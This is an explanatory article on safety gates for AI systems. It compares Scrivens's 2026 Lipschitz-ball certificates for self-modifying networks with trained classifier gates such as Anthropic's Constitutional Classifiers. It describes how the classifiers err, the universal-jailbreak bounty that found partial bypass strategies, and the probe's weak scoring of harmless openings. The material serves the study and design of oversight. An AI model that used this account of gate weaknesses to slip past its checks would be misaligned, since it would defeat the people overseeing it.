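# Lipschitz-ball certificates and trained classifiers as safety checks for neural networks

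## What a safety check decides and what a Lipschitz certificate proves

A safety check on an AI system, also called a gate, allows something or blocks it before it takes effect. Many gates are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a new case is safe. A gate can also be a verifier, which accepts only when it has a mathematical proof that a stated property holds. One of the simplest such proofs uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a network has the property at one checked point with room to spare, this limit guarantees that it keeps the property everywhere within a certain distance of that point. The points within that distance form a Lipschitz ball. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes replacing classifiers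 with such balls in systems that modify themselves.

### Layers, transformers and fine-tuning

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the plain kind that *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) takes as its standard case, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of biases. It then sets every negative result to zero, a step called ReLU. The last layer skips ReLU and returns one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases (from here on, both called weights) until the labels fit the examples.

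A transformer, the design behind large language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers. Its distinctive part, the attention layer, replaces each token's list with a weighted average of lists computed from all the tokens in view. The layer computes the weights from the tokens, so how much a word contributes depends on the words around it.

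Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. When Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, LoRA left 1,261,568 numbers to train, and each training step produced candidate new values for them.

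### What a gate judges, and how it errs

A gate may classify a prompt before the model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that does this. Its developers first wrote a "constitution" that describes the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security analysis. They then generated the training examples from that document, because they reasoned that a topic label like "cyber abuse" covers both harmful and harmless requests, so a list of topics does not determine which requests to block.

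A gate may instead check an output, alone or together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares an older design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, against newer ones that evaluate the whole exchange. The production version puts a linear probe, which takes very little compute, in front of a heavier ensemble of classifiers. Its developers counted how often each system refused real traffic in its first week, since blocking ordinary users is a problem even when a gate catches every attacker.

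The third possibility is a proposed change to the weights. Wrongly accepting such a change alters every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas a mistake by a prompt gate lets through one request.

All three cases need a test that defines what "safe" means. Scrivens calls this test the oracle and assumes that it takes a lot of computation, as an exhaustive simulation would. The gate exists because running the oracle every time would be impractical. In his smallest experiment, a simulated robot steering around obstacles, the oracle took 410 milliseconds per check and the ball gate took 0.01 milliseconds.

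Two rates describe a gate's mistakes. The false acceptance rate, δ, is the share of unsafe cases that the gate accepts. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of safe cases that it accepts. A classifier gate gives each case a score and accepts those above a threshold, and whoever sets the threshold trades one rate against the other. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe cases follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. The best gate possible under that assumption obeys a formula that Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, uses throughout his theory:

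TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Here Δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With Δ = 2, and with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe cases, the formula gives these counts:

| Threshold | Unsafe accepted | Unsafe rejected | Safe accepted | Safe rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (δ = 10%) | 100 | 900 | 764 | 236 |
| Strict (δ = 1%) | 10 | 990 | 372 | 628 |
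| Very strict (δ = 0.1%) | 1 | 999 | 138 | 862 |

To cut its false acceptances from 100 to 1, this gate must reject more than four fifths of the safe cases it used to accept. A better classifier reduces this loss by moving the curves further apart. At Δ = 3, the strict gate accepts 750 safe cases instead of 372. But as long as the curves overlap everywhere, any threshold that accepts some safe cases also accepts some unsafe ones.

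The share of accepted cases that are unsafe depends on both rates and on how common unsafe cases are. If 1,000 of 100,000 cases are unsafe, the strict gate at Δ = 2 would accept 10 unsafe cases and about 36,800 safe ones, so roughly one in 3,700 accepted cases would be unsafe.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a case that violates the property. Its false acceptance rate is therefore zero, however the cases are distributed. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound.

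A sound verifier is more useful the more safe cases it can prove. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves all of them. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A counterexample is a concrete input on which the property fails.

Li and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method for it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, describes this result as a trade-off in which a tool can, in practice, have only two of soundness, completeness and speed. Early tools were sound and complete but slow. Later ones, written for larger networks, are mostly sound and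 faster but incomplete.

An incomplete verifier rejects safe cases because it checks a set of outputs larger than the set the network can produce. For example, suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units each copy x, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, so the property "the output stays below 0.5" holds. A fast verifier that tracks only the range of each unit finds that both lie between 0 and 1, but it doesn't track that they are equal, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove the property, so the verifier rejects a safe network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same effect in general terms, noting that the computed set of outputs can extend beyond the permitted region while the real outputs all stay inside it.

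A refusal from an incomplete verifier can therefore mean either that the case is unsafe or that the method is too loose, as Li and colleagues point out. They use "false positive" for a case that the verifier wrongly certified, whereas in the 2022 survey the term means a safe case that the verifier rejected.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two points, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. For example, f(x) = 3x has L = 3. A speed limit gives the same kind of bound. A driver who is 100 kilometres from the border and never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour needs at least two hours to reach it, whichever road she takes.

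The certificate follows in two lines. Let g be a quantity with Lipschitz constant L that is positive as long as the property holds, and let its value at the checked point x₀ be m, the margin. Then for every other point x:

g(x) ≥ g(x₀) − L·‖x − x₀‖ = m − L·‖x − x₀‖

m − L·‖x − x₀‖ > 0 whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < m/L

The double bars stand for distance. The property holds throughout the ball of radius r = m/L around x₀, so there is no need to test any other point in it.

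For a classifier's label, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and the label cannot change within a distance of the margin divided by √2·L. For example, an image classifier's vector of class scores might have L = 1, with Euclidean (straight-line) distance for both images and scores, and the top two scores on some image might differ by 2.0. The label can change only if another score reaches the top score. The smallest change to the score vector that allows this lowers the top score by 1.0 and raises the second by 1.0, a distance of √(1² + 1²) = √2. Since L = 1, the image must move at least as far, so the label cannot change within 2.0/(√2·1), about 1.41.

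Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave an early statement of this radius, the margin divided by √2·L, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor √2 depends on how distance is measured. It becomes 2 when distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, according to the general formula in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). The same margin, with L = 1 in that measure, then gives a radius of 1.0.

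The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin in the example to 20, but it also raises L to 10, so the radius stays at 1.41. An ordinary network can have a large margin on an image and still lose it after a tiny change, because its L is enormous or unknown. Any L that is an upper bound gives a valid certificate, and an overestimate only shrinks the ball.

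The certified radius is a lower bound on the real distance to a change of label, and that distance may be much larger. The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the network than its margin and L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that, for any given margin and L, some function with exactly those values has its top two scores tied at the certified distance.

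Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may resist every perturbation in practice even though we have no way to prove it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have margins too small for its certificates to be useful. They also warn that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model classifies a lorry as a bridge with high confidence, the certificate guarantees the same mistake throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose labels are proven stable out to a given radius.

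### The same argument for weights

The two-line derivation also works when x is the network's weights instead of its input. With the inputs fixed, the same inequality bounds how much a change to the weights can change the behaviour. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) proves that, for a classifier with a fixed input, the margin gives a lower bound on how far the weights must move before the prediction can change.

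Scrivens builds his gate on a version for controllers. It starts from weights θ₀ that the oracle has checked on an operating domain, which is a fixed list of situations. In the robot experiment, the controller has 240 weights and the domain is 100 pairs of a starting point and a target, in an arena with three round obstacles. The margin m is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle at any moment, over all the pairs. The constant L bounds how far any of the robot's paths can shift per unit of change in the weights. New weights θ pass if their distance from θ₀ is less than r = m/L. No path can then shift by as much as m, so none can reach an obstacle. The √2 disappears because m and L now both refer to the robot's position, and there are no longer two competing scores to compare.

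With m = 0.3260 and L = 44.57, the radius is 0.0073. Scrivens drew 200 random sets of weights from inside that ball, and all 200 were safe. But 44.57 is an estimate. He perturbed the weights 300 times and multiplied the steepest response he saw by 2.5. A sample can miss the steepest direction, so this radius is proven safe only if 44.57 really is an upper bound. For another controller of the same size, he derives a constant of 141.1 by analysis and presents it as provable. That constant gives a smaller radius of 0.0021.

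| | Input-space certificate | Parameter-space certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The weights | The inputs in the operating domain |
| What may vary | The input, within r of a given input | The weights, within r of given weights |
| Question | Is this network safe on all nearby inputs? | Are all nearby networks safe on these inputs? |
| Typical use | Certifying a model that will not change | Gating a change to a model |

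Scrivens draws a similar comparison, but he describes the input-space question as whether the network is safe "on all inputs". This is too broad, because the verified set he lists beside it is a ball around one input. Neither certificate implies the other. Fine-tuning a network invalidates the input-space certificates issued for its old weights, and a certified ball of weights doesn't cover inputs outside the list, even one very close to an input on it. To cover changes in both, we need an input constant and a weight constant. The behaviour can change by at most the input constant times the change in the input, plus the weight constant times the change in the weights, and the property holds as long as that sum is below m. The input constant must hold for every network in the ball, which is a stronger claim than a bound for one network.

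### What the certificate names

A verifier needs a precise statement of the property it checks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) writes each property as a condition on the input, a computation, and a condition on the output. In one of its examples, the input lies within 0.1 of 1, the network returns its input unchanged, and the output should be at least 1. This property is false because an input of 0.99 gives an output of 0.99. If the input condition were "between 1 and 1.1", the same network would pass and the proof would be valid, but it would not cover an input of 0.99.

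A certificate covers only the property, region and domain stated in it. For the robot, the property is that its centre stays out of the obstacles, the region is a ball of radius 0.0073 in the space of weights, and the domain is the 100 pairs. A controller that passes the check may still hit an obstacle from a starting point outside those pairs, or use twice the energy, without contradicting the proof. Scrivens puts this restriction first among the limitations he lists. He also notes that a classifier's statistical guarantee no longer holds when the cases stop resembling its training data.

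Scrivens's runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how much the oracle's decisions depend on the domain. The oracle in these runs was a short list of adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, it rejected none of the 42 sets of weights it checked. In another run, with fifty prompts from five categories of attack, it rejected 20 of 49.

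## The case for gating with a Lipschitz ball

Scrivens starts with an AI system that keeps changing itself indefinitely. At each step, the system proposes new weights and a gate accepts or rejects them. An error rate that would be tolerable for a single decision becomes a problem over many, because one mistake can corrupt everything that follows. If every proposal were unsafe and the gate accepted 1% of them, the chance of getting through 500 proposals without a mistake would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

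He claims that a classifier gate can keep this risk bounded only by accepting almost no changes, while a ball of weights proven safe lets the system keep accepting changes without risk.

### Bounded risk and unbounded utility

Write δₙ and TPRₙ for the gate's false acceptance rate and true positive rate at step n. Scrivens calls a gate adequate for self-improvement if it meets two conditions:

Σ δₙ < ∞ (bounded risk)

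Σ TPRₙ = ∞ (unbounded utility)

The sum of the δₙ is the expected number of unsafe changes the gate would accept if every proposal were unsafe. If the steps are independent, the chance that it never accepts one is the product (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…, which stays above zero when the sum is finite and no δₙ equals 1. For example, with δₙ = 0.1/n² the sum is about 0.16 and the product is about 84%. With δₙ = 0.1/n the rate also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit and a mistake becomes certain in the long run.

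Unbounded utility rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting everything. If the sum of the TPRₙ is finite, the system almost surely stops improving after finitely many steps. Scrivens describes unbounded utility as the weakest condition that still excludes trivial safety, since it doesn't require improvements at any particular rate. He doesn't require a fixed number of accepted changes, because any number would be arbitrary for a self-improving system with no natural stopping point.

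### The bound for a single step

A classifier gate usually works from a summary of the proposed weights, called its features. Let P⁺ be the distribution of the features among safe changes and P⁻ their distribution among unsafe ones. Scrivens assumes that any set of feature values with zero probability under P⁻ also has zero probability under P⁺. Under this assumption, a classifier that has a nonzero chance of accepting a safe change also has a nonzero chance of accepting an unsafe one.

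He gives two reasons for the assumption. First, if the distributions separated perfectly, checking which side a change falls on would be an error-free test, and nobody would need a further gate. Second, if random changes can reach every point in weight space and the boundary between safe and unsafe is smooth, each small neighbourhood of feature values should contain both safe and unsafe changes.

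The bound depends on how different the two distributions are. Let ℓ(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feature value x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1, is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log ∫ ℓ^α dP⁻

where the integral is the average of ℓ^α over unsafe changes. If the distributions are identical, ℓ equals 1 everywhere and D_α is zero. It grows when some feature values are much more common among safe changes, and a larger α gives those values more weight. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie Δ standard deviations apart, D_α = αΔ²/2.

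Now let A be the set of feature values that the classifier accepts, and let 1_A be the function that equals 1 inside A and 0 outside it. The false acceptance rate δ is the probability of A under P⁻. The true positive rate is its probability under P⁺, which we can rewrite as an average over unsafe changes:

TPR = ∫ ℓ · 1_A dP⁻

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by a product of integrals. For non-negative functions f and g,

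∫ f·g dP⁻ ≤ (∫ f^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · (∫ g^(α/(α−1)) dP⁻)^((α−1)/α)

Take f = ℓ and g = 1_A. Raising 1_A to a power changes nothing, because its only values are 0 and 1, so the second integral is simply δ. The second factor is therefore δ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α. By the definition of D_α, the first integral equals exp((α − 1)·D_α), and taking it to the power 1/α gives exp(β·D_α). So

TPR ≤ C·δ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and C = exp(β·D_α)

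C depends only on α and on how well the features separate safe from unsafe changes, not on the classifier's design or training data. Since β lies between 0 and 1, the bound goes to zero as δ does, but more slowly.

For bell curves with Δ = 1, choosing α = 3 gives D_α = 1.5, β = 2/3 and C = e, about 2.72. At δ = 0.1%, the bound limits the TPR to 2.7%. The best possible classifier reaches 1.8%, so the bound is fairly close. Scrivens says that this inequality is standard and that his new result comes from applying it at every step of a long sequence.

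### Why total acceptance stays finite

Suppose that the false acceptance rate falls as a power of n, so that δₙ ≤ c/n^p for some p above 1. Any such schedule meets the condition of bounded risk. Substituting it into the bound gives

TPRₙ ≤ C·c^β / n^(pβ)

A sum of terms 1/n^q is finite exactly when q > 1, so the total acceptance is finite if pβ > 1, or equivalently α > p/(p − 1). We can choose α, so we only need D_α to be finite for some α above that value. For bell curves, it is finite for every α. Therefore, under overlap, bounded risk on a power-law schedule implies bounded utility, which is Scrivens's Theorem 1.

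The totals can be very small. With δₙ = 0.1/n², Δ = 1 and α = 3, as before, pβ is 4/3 and the sum of the TPRₙ is at most 2.72 × 0.215 × 3.60, or about 2.1. Even if the system ran forever and every proposal were safe, we would expect this gate to accept at most about two of them.

Scrivens gives a second proof that does not use Hölder's inequality. For each possible safe change, he counts the steps at which the best classifier would have accepted it, and then averages these counts. For Δ = 1 and p = 2, he reports that this proof gives a limit of 1.76, compared with 2.03 from Hölder's inequality.

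Scrivens also names an exception, the schedule δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), which falls more slowly than any power law with p above 1 but still has a finite sum. When we raise it to a power β below 1, the sum diverges, so the bound no longer limits total acceptance. He concedes that the best classifier may then satisfy both conditions, and for bell curves it does. At small δ the best TPR is roughly δ·exp(Δ·√(2 ln(1/δ)) − Δ²/2), and the exponential factor eventually outgrows ln² n, so the sum of the TPRₙ is infinite.

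Scrivens replies that power-law schedules cover every risk budget that matters in practice, and that another of his theorems limits what a classifier can do under any schedule over a finite number of steps.

### A ceiling for runs of finite length

That theorem, his Theorem 5, fixes the number of steps N and a total risk budget B, the sum of the δₙ over the run. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best classifier at a given false acceptance rate δ accepts whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. For bell curves, its TPR is Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), the formula used earlier for a single threshold.

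This curve is concave, which means that each further unit of risk buys less acceptance than the one before. Moving risk from a step with a high δ to a step with a low one therefore raises the total. The best plan spends the same amount, B/N, at every step, and the ceiling on the sum of the TPRₙ is

U* = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

With N = 1,000,000, B = 1 and Δ = 1, each step may carry a risk of at most one in a million. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.753, and adding Δ gives −3.753. The best classifier therefore accepts a safe proposal with probability Φ(−3.753), which is about 0.0000872. If all million proposals were safe, it would accept about 87 of them.

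Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a sound verifier assumed to accept half of the safe changes at every step. The verifier's figure therefore grows in proportion to N.

| Steps (N) | Classifier ceiling (B = 1, Δ = 1) | Verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

The classifier's ceiling keeps rising, but more slowly than any positive power of N. It also depends heavily on Δ. At Δ = 2, the ceiling for a million steps would be almost 3,000. But on three simulated robots, Scrivens measured values of Δ from only 0.059 to 0.091. At 0.091, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1.6, not much more than the total of 1 for a gate that ignores the features and accepts one change in a million at random.

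A gate that has to become steadily more accurate also needs more and more labelled examples. Scrivens argues from a standard result in learning theory that a training set must grow in proportion to n^(2p) to support δₙ = c/n^p. With p = 2, step 10 needs 10,000 times as many examples as step 1. A system that gathers a fixed number of new labels per step falls behind. In his simulation, a simple classifier that received five new labels per step was short of data at all 200 steps.

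### How the ball gate meets both conditions

By Theorem 2, a verifier can have δₙ = 0 at every step and still accept without limit. The proof constructs a ball of radius r = m/L around checked weights θ₀. No weights inside the ball can violate the property, so the total risk is zero.

For utility, Scrivens models each proposal as θ₀ plus random noise, drawn independently for each of the d weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The length of such a change is close to σ·√d. The chance that it falls inside the ball is

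P(χ²_d < r²/σ²)

where χ²_d stands for the sum of the squares of d independent draws from a standard bell curve. This chance is above zero and is the same at every step, so the expected number of accepted changes grows without limit. In practice a system that improves will move away from θ₀, and Scrivens then has the oracle check a new centre and builds a new ball around it.

Hölder's inequality holds for any acceptance region, including a ball, so whether a gate can escape the resulting limit depends on where safe and unsafe changes overlap. A classifier uses features in which the two are mixed, and according to Scrivens, δ = 0 then forces TPR = 0. The verifier instead relies on a proof that one region of the weight space contains no unsafe changes. Scrivens concludes that the gap between the two kinds of gate is structural and that no amount of training can close it.

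Scrivens applied the construction to a simulated robot, drawing 5,000 random controllers with 240 weights each and keeping the one with the widest margin. That controller's ball has the radius of 0.0073 worked out earlier from m = 0.3260 and L = 44.57.

He then ran the gate on 500 proposals with σ = 0.00033. At that size, a typical change has length 0.00033 × √240, or about 0.0051, which is well inside the ball. The gate accepted all 500, and none was unsafe. The 500 decisions took about 5 milliseconds of computing, whereas the oracle would have needed almost three and a half minutes. The ball gate is this fast because it only measures the distance between two lists of 240 numbers and never simulates the robot.

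The 500 proposals must have been separate variations on θ₀, because a typical path would have left the ball by the third step if the system had added each accepted change to the one before. Since this L is only an estimate, the observed zero is not proven.

### Eighteen classifiers on the same robot

Scrivens tested classifier gates on a controller of the same size, but with changes (σ = 0.01) about thirty times as large as those used for the ball. About 19% of these changes to a safe controller kept it safe, so the gates had both safe and unsafe changes to tell apart.

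Three of the eighteen gates were designed for the task, and he ran each for 500 steps. The first was a small neural network trained once on 200 labelled changes. It accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, and barely improved over the run. The second had the same design, but he retrained it every 50 steps on all the data collected so far. It rejected everything after step 42. The third combined a control barrier function, a formula from control theory meant to keep a system away from a forbidden region, with a boundary estimate that it updated during the run. It accepted 9% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones, which is worse than chance.

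The other fifteen configurations were standard classifiers, each trained on 1,000 labelled changes. They included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests, linear support vector machines, a Bayesian classifier and a deeper neural network. Scrivens gave them one of three sets of inputs describing the proposal: 13 hand-picked statistics, such as the size of each weight matrix, all 240 raw weights, or both. He counted a gate as failing if its false acceptance rate settled at a positive constant, because the sum of that rate over endless changes is infinite. All fifteen failed. The deeper network classified every training example correctly but still accepted unsafe changes almost as often as safe ones. Its totals for unsafe and safe changes were 52 and 66 with the raw weights, and 57 and 70 with the combined features.

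He repeated the comparison with five classifiers on three standard simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: a two-jointed arm, a three-link swimmer and a running figure. Safety in these tests meant keeping the average reward above a threshold.

| Gate | Robot (weights) | Size of change (σ) | Σδ | ΣTPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classifier configurations | Point robot (240) | 0.01 | 49–89 | 64–112 |
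| 5 classifiers | Arm (496) | 0.01–0.2 | 46–58 | 54–67 |
| 5 classifiers | Swimmer (1,408) | 0.01–0.2 | 62–92 | 70–108 |
| 5 classifiers | Runner (1,824) | 0.079 | 146–180 | 139–168 |
| Ball | Point robot (240) | 0.00033 | 0 | 500 |
| Ball | Arm (496) | 0.00454 | 0 | 107 of 200 accepted |
| Ball | Swimmer (1,408) | 0.000408 | 0 | 105 of 200 accepted |

For the arm and the swimmer, Scrivens gives only the range of σ that covers all his classifier tests. On the runner, every classifier accepted unsafe changes at a higher rate than safe ones. He also drew 50 sets of weights from inside the runner's certified ball and found all 50 safe. But the ball's radius was 0.375, and a typical change in the classifier test was about nine times as long.

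To test whether these classifiers failed only because the features were poor, he also generated artificial data in which he could set Δ. At Δ = 2, the best classifier reached a TPR of 86% but still failed, because its false acceptance rate of 18.5% at every step adds up without limit. At that separation, the ceiling for 500 steps with a budget of 1 was 95, compared with 500 for a ball that accepts everything.

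These experiments test the classifiers at their ordinary thresholds, and none of the fifteen standard configurations became stricter over time. They show that such gates violate bounded risk. Scrivens relies on Theorem 1 for the other half of the argument, since it implies that a gate with a stricter threshold would lose its utility.

### Comparison with safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning offers other ways to restrict a controller while it learns, and Scrivens turned three of them into gates. The first follows constrained policy optimisation, which improves a controller while keeping expected rule-breaking under a limit. The second follows Lyapunov methods, which track an energy-like quantity and reject behaviour that makes it grow too quickly. The third is a shield, which blocks anything that breaks the safety rule in simulation.

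All three need simulated runs to reach a decision. Scrivens therefore tested two versions of each over 200 proposals, one with a limited number of short runs and one with full access to the oracle. The changes again had σ = 0.01.

| Gate | Σδ, limited runs | ΣTPR, limited runs | Σδ, full oracle | ΣTPR, full oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | 17 | 49 | 0 | 37 |
| Lyapunov | 34 | 108 | 52 | 37 |
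| Shield | 54 | 146 | 0 | 78 |
| Ball, σ = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball, smaller σ | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

With limited runs, all three accepted unsafe changes. With the full oracle, constrained optimisation and the shield made no mistakes, but Scrivens points out that they were then in effect running the oracle on every proposal, which a gate is supposed to avoid. By his figures, the ball is 2,000 times as fast.

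The ball accepted no changes of the size used to test the other gates. A typical change at σ = 0.01 is about 0.155 long, many times the radius of any ball he built for a controller of this size, and he puts the chance of acceptance below one in a million. The 500 in the last row is for changes small enough to fit inside the ball. It cannot come from a run of 200 proposals, and it matches the total from the earlier test of 500. The preprint's summary therefore claims more than the experiments support. They support the narrower claim that the ball certifies small changes with almost no computation, while the alternatives must either simulate each change or accept some unsafe ones.

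### Replies to objections

Scrivens argues that the bound still applies when a gate combines several different classifiers so that each can catch errors the others miss. A gate that accepts only when all of them accept still divides the feature values into an accepted set and a rejected set, so it is also a classifier. He says the bound also applies to a gate that learns as it goes, because experience can change which point on the trade-off curve the gate picks at each step but not the curve, which depends on the two distributions.

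He uses the finite ceiling, which needs no infinite sums, to answer the possible objection that no real system runs forever. At 10,000 steps, the ceiling limits the classifier to about 33 accepted changes, compared with 5,000 for the verifier. He accepts that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 steps or fewer if the risk budget is generous. He uses "impossibility" to mean that no classifier meets both conditions at once, and he agrees that a classifier can be useful before it reaches the ceiling.

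Another possible objection is that a classifier is at least meant to generalise beyond the ball's fixed list of situations. Scrivens replies that a classifier's guarantee is tied to its training data and, even there, holds only with some probability. Both gates need fresh validation if new obstacles appear, but the verifier's answer is exact within its domain. He adds that safety standards for aircraft software and road vehicles also certify a system for a defined set of operating conditions.

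He responds most carefully to the objection that the ball is no more certain than a classifier if L is only an estimate. He argues that a classifier under overlap must, mathematically, have a false acceptance rate above zero. With the ball, the doubt is about the value of L, and engineers can test the estimate, improve it and, in small networks, replace it with a proven bound. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what engineers could achieve later. A gate that runs today on an underestimate of L can accept an unsafe change just as a classifier can, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

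Scrivens also lists settings that his theorems don't cover, including those where features completely separate safe from unsafe changes, where weights can take only discrete values, and where the system is so far from danger that every possible change is safe. Another is a design that confines changes to a region someone has already checked. A classifier may succeed there because the restriction has removed the overlap between safe and unsafe changes.

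### The standing of the two preprints

Scrivens is the sole author of both preprints, which date from March 2026. The experimental paper's record on Zenodo, an open repository, lists the author as an independent researcher and shows version 1, posted on 26 March. The theory paper refers to a future journal submission. Neither paper had a known peer-reviewed version or technical reply as of early October 2026. The experiments therefore rest on one person's code and reporting, although the proofs are short enough for a reader to check line by line.

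The only known outside discussion is harryfloyd's blog post *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, which accepts the experimental results as Scrivens reports them, without repeating the experiments or testing the theorems. The post also argues that a verifier returns its verdict with reasons that other people can challenge, whereas a classifier returns only a label.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a later paper, derives a related limit from the theory of computation. It considers a gate that must always return an answer and handle every possible self-modifying program, including programs that refer to the gate itself. Such a gate can be sound, but then it cannot be complete, so it will reject some real improvements. The result does not hold when evaluation is bounded, and the paper allows that gates can be useful in restricted settings. It recommends one-sided checks,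 which give up completeness for safety. The Lipschitz ball is one such check. However, the paper recommends combining these checks with sandboxing, staged deployment and limits on the kinds of update a system may propose, whereas Scrivens would base the decision on verification.

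## The case for gating with trained classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both use trained classifiers to guard their most capable models, partly because of the kind of harm they want to stop. Experts can describe in ordinary language what counts as real help with making a chemical weapon and recognise examples of it, which is enough to train a classifier, but nobody has turned this harm into a condition that a verifier could prove.

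A classifier gate also works on a model of any size, because it needs only the text of the conversation or the numbers the model computes while answering. When someone finds a kind of failure the gate misses, the developers can retrain it. They can also measure its error rate, and they justify using the gate with these measurements rather than a proof.

### From a written policy to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published design, which was meant to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

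As with HaloGuard 1.0, the developers start with a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, with harmless and harmful answers. The developers translate and rephrase these examples to produce more, and have another model add simulated attacks. They also include ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifier learns to let them through.

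Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this data as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

To set the thresholds, they tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms, meaning harmless requests that the gate refuses. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public collection of real conversations. They therefore limited false alarms first and accepted whatever false acceptance rate followed. Scrivens instead fixes the total risk and then asks how many safe cases the gate can accept.

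Larger classifiers also caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, so this kind of gate improves with scale, unlike exact verification.

### Two tests of the 2025 design

For the first test, Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype. It invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine described strategies that got more than six answered at that level.

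But the prototype was too strict to deploy. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The developers then extended the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers on a constitution for chemical weapons. They ran an automated test of the new gate on 5,681 attack prompts, built with techniques they had not used to vary the training data. The system blocked more than 95% of the attacks with the classifiers, while the same model blocked 14% with only its own safety training. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is only 19 conversations, so chance alone could move the figure by about 0.17 points either way. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

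The two tests covered different gates. People spent thousands of hours attacking a gate that nobody could deploy, and they never attacked the one with the low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the improved method to the original constitution. The resulting gate refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the recorded attacks than the prototype had, but they note that those attacks had not been aimed at it.

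### The 2026 cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports both kinds of measurement on one system. Its main saving comes from the linear probe. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

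Here a stands for the activations, w and b are values set during training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe takes little extra computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already produced. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, according to the paper. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

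The probe has to score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges start harmlessly. The developers averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score.

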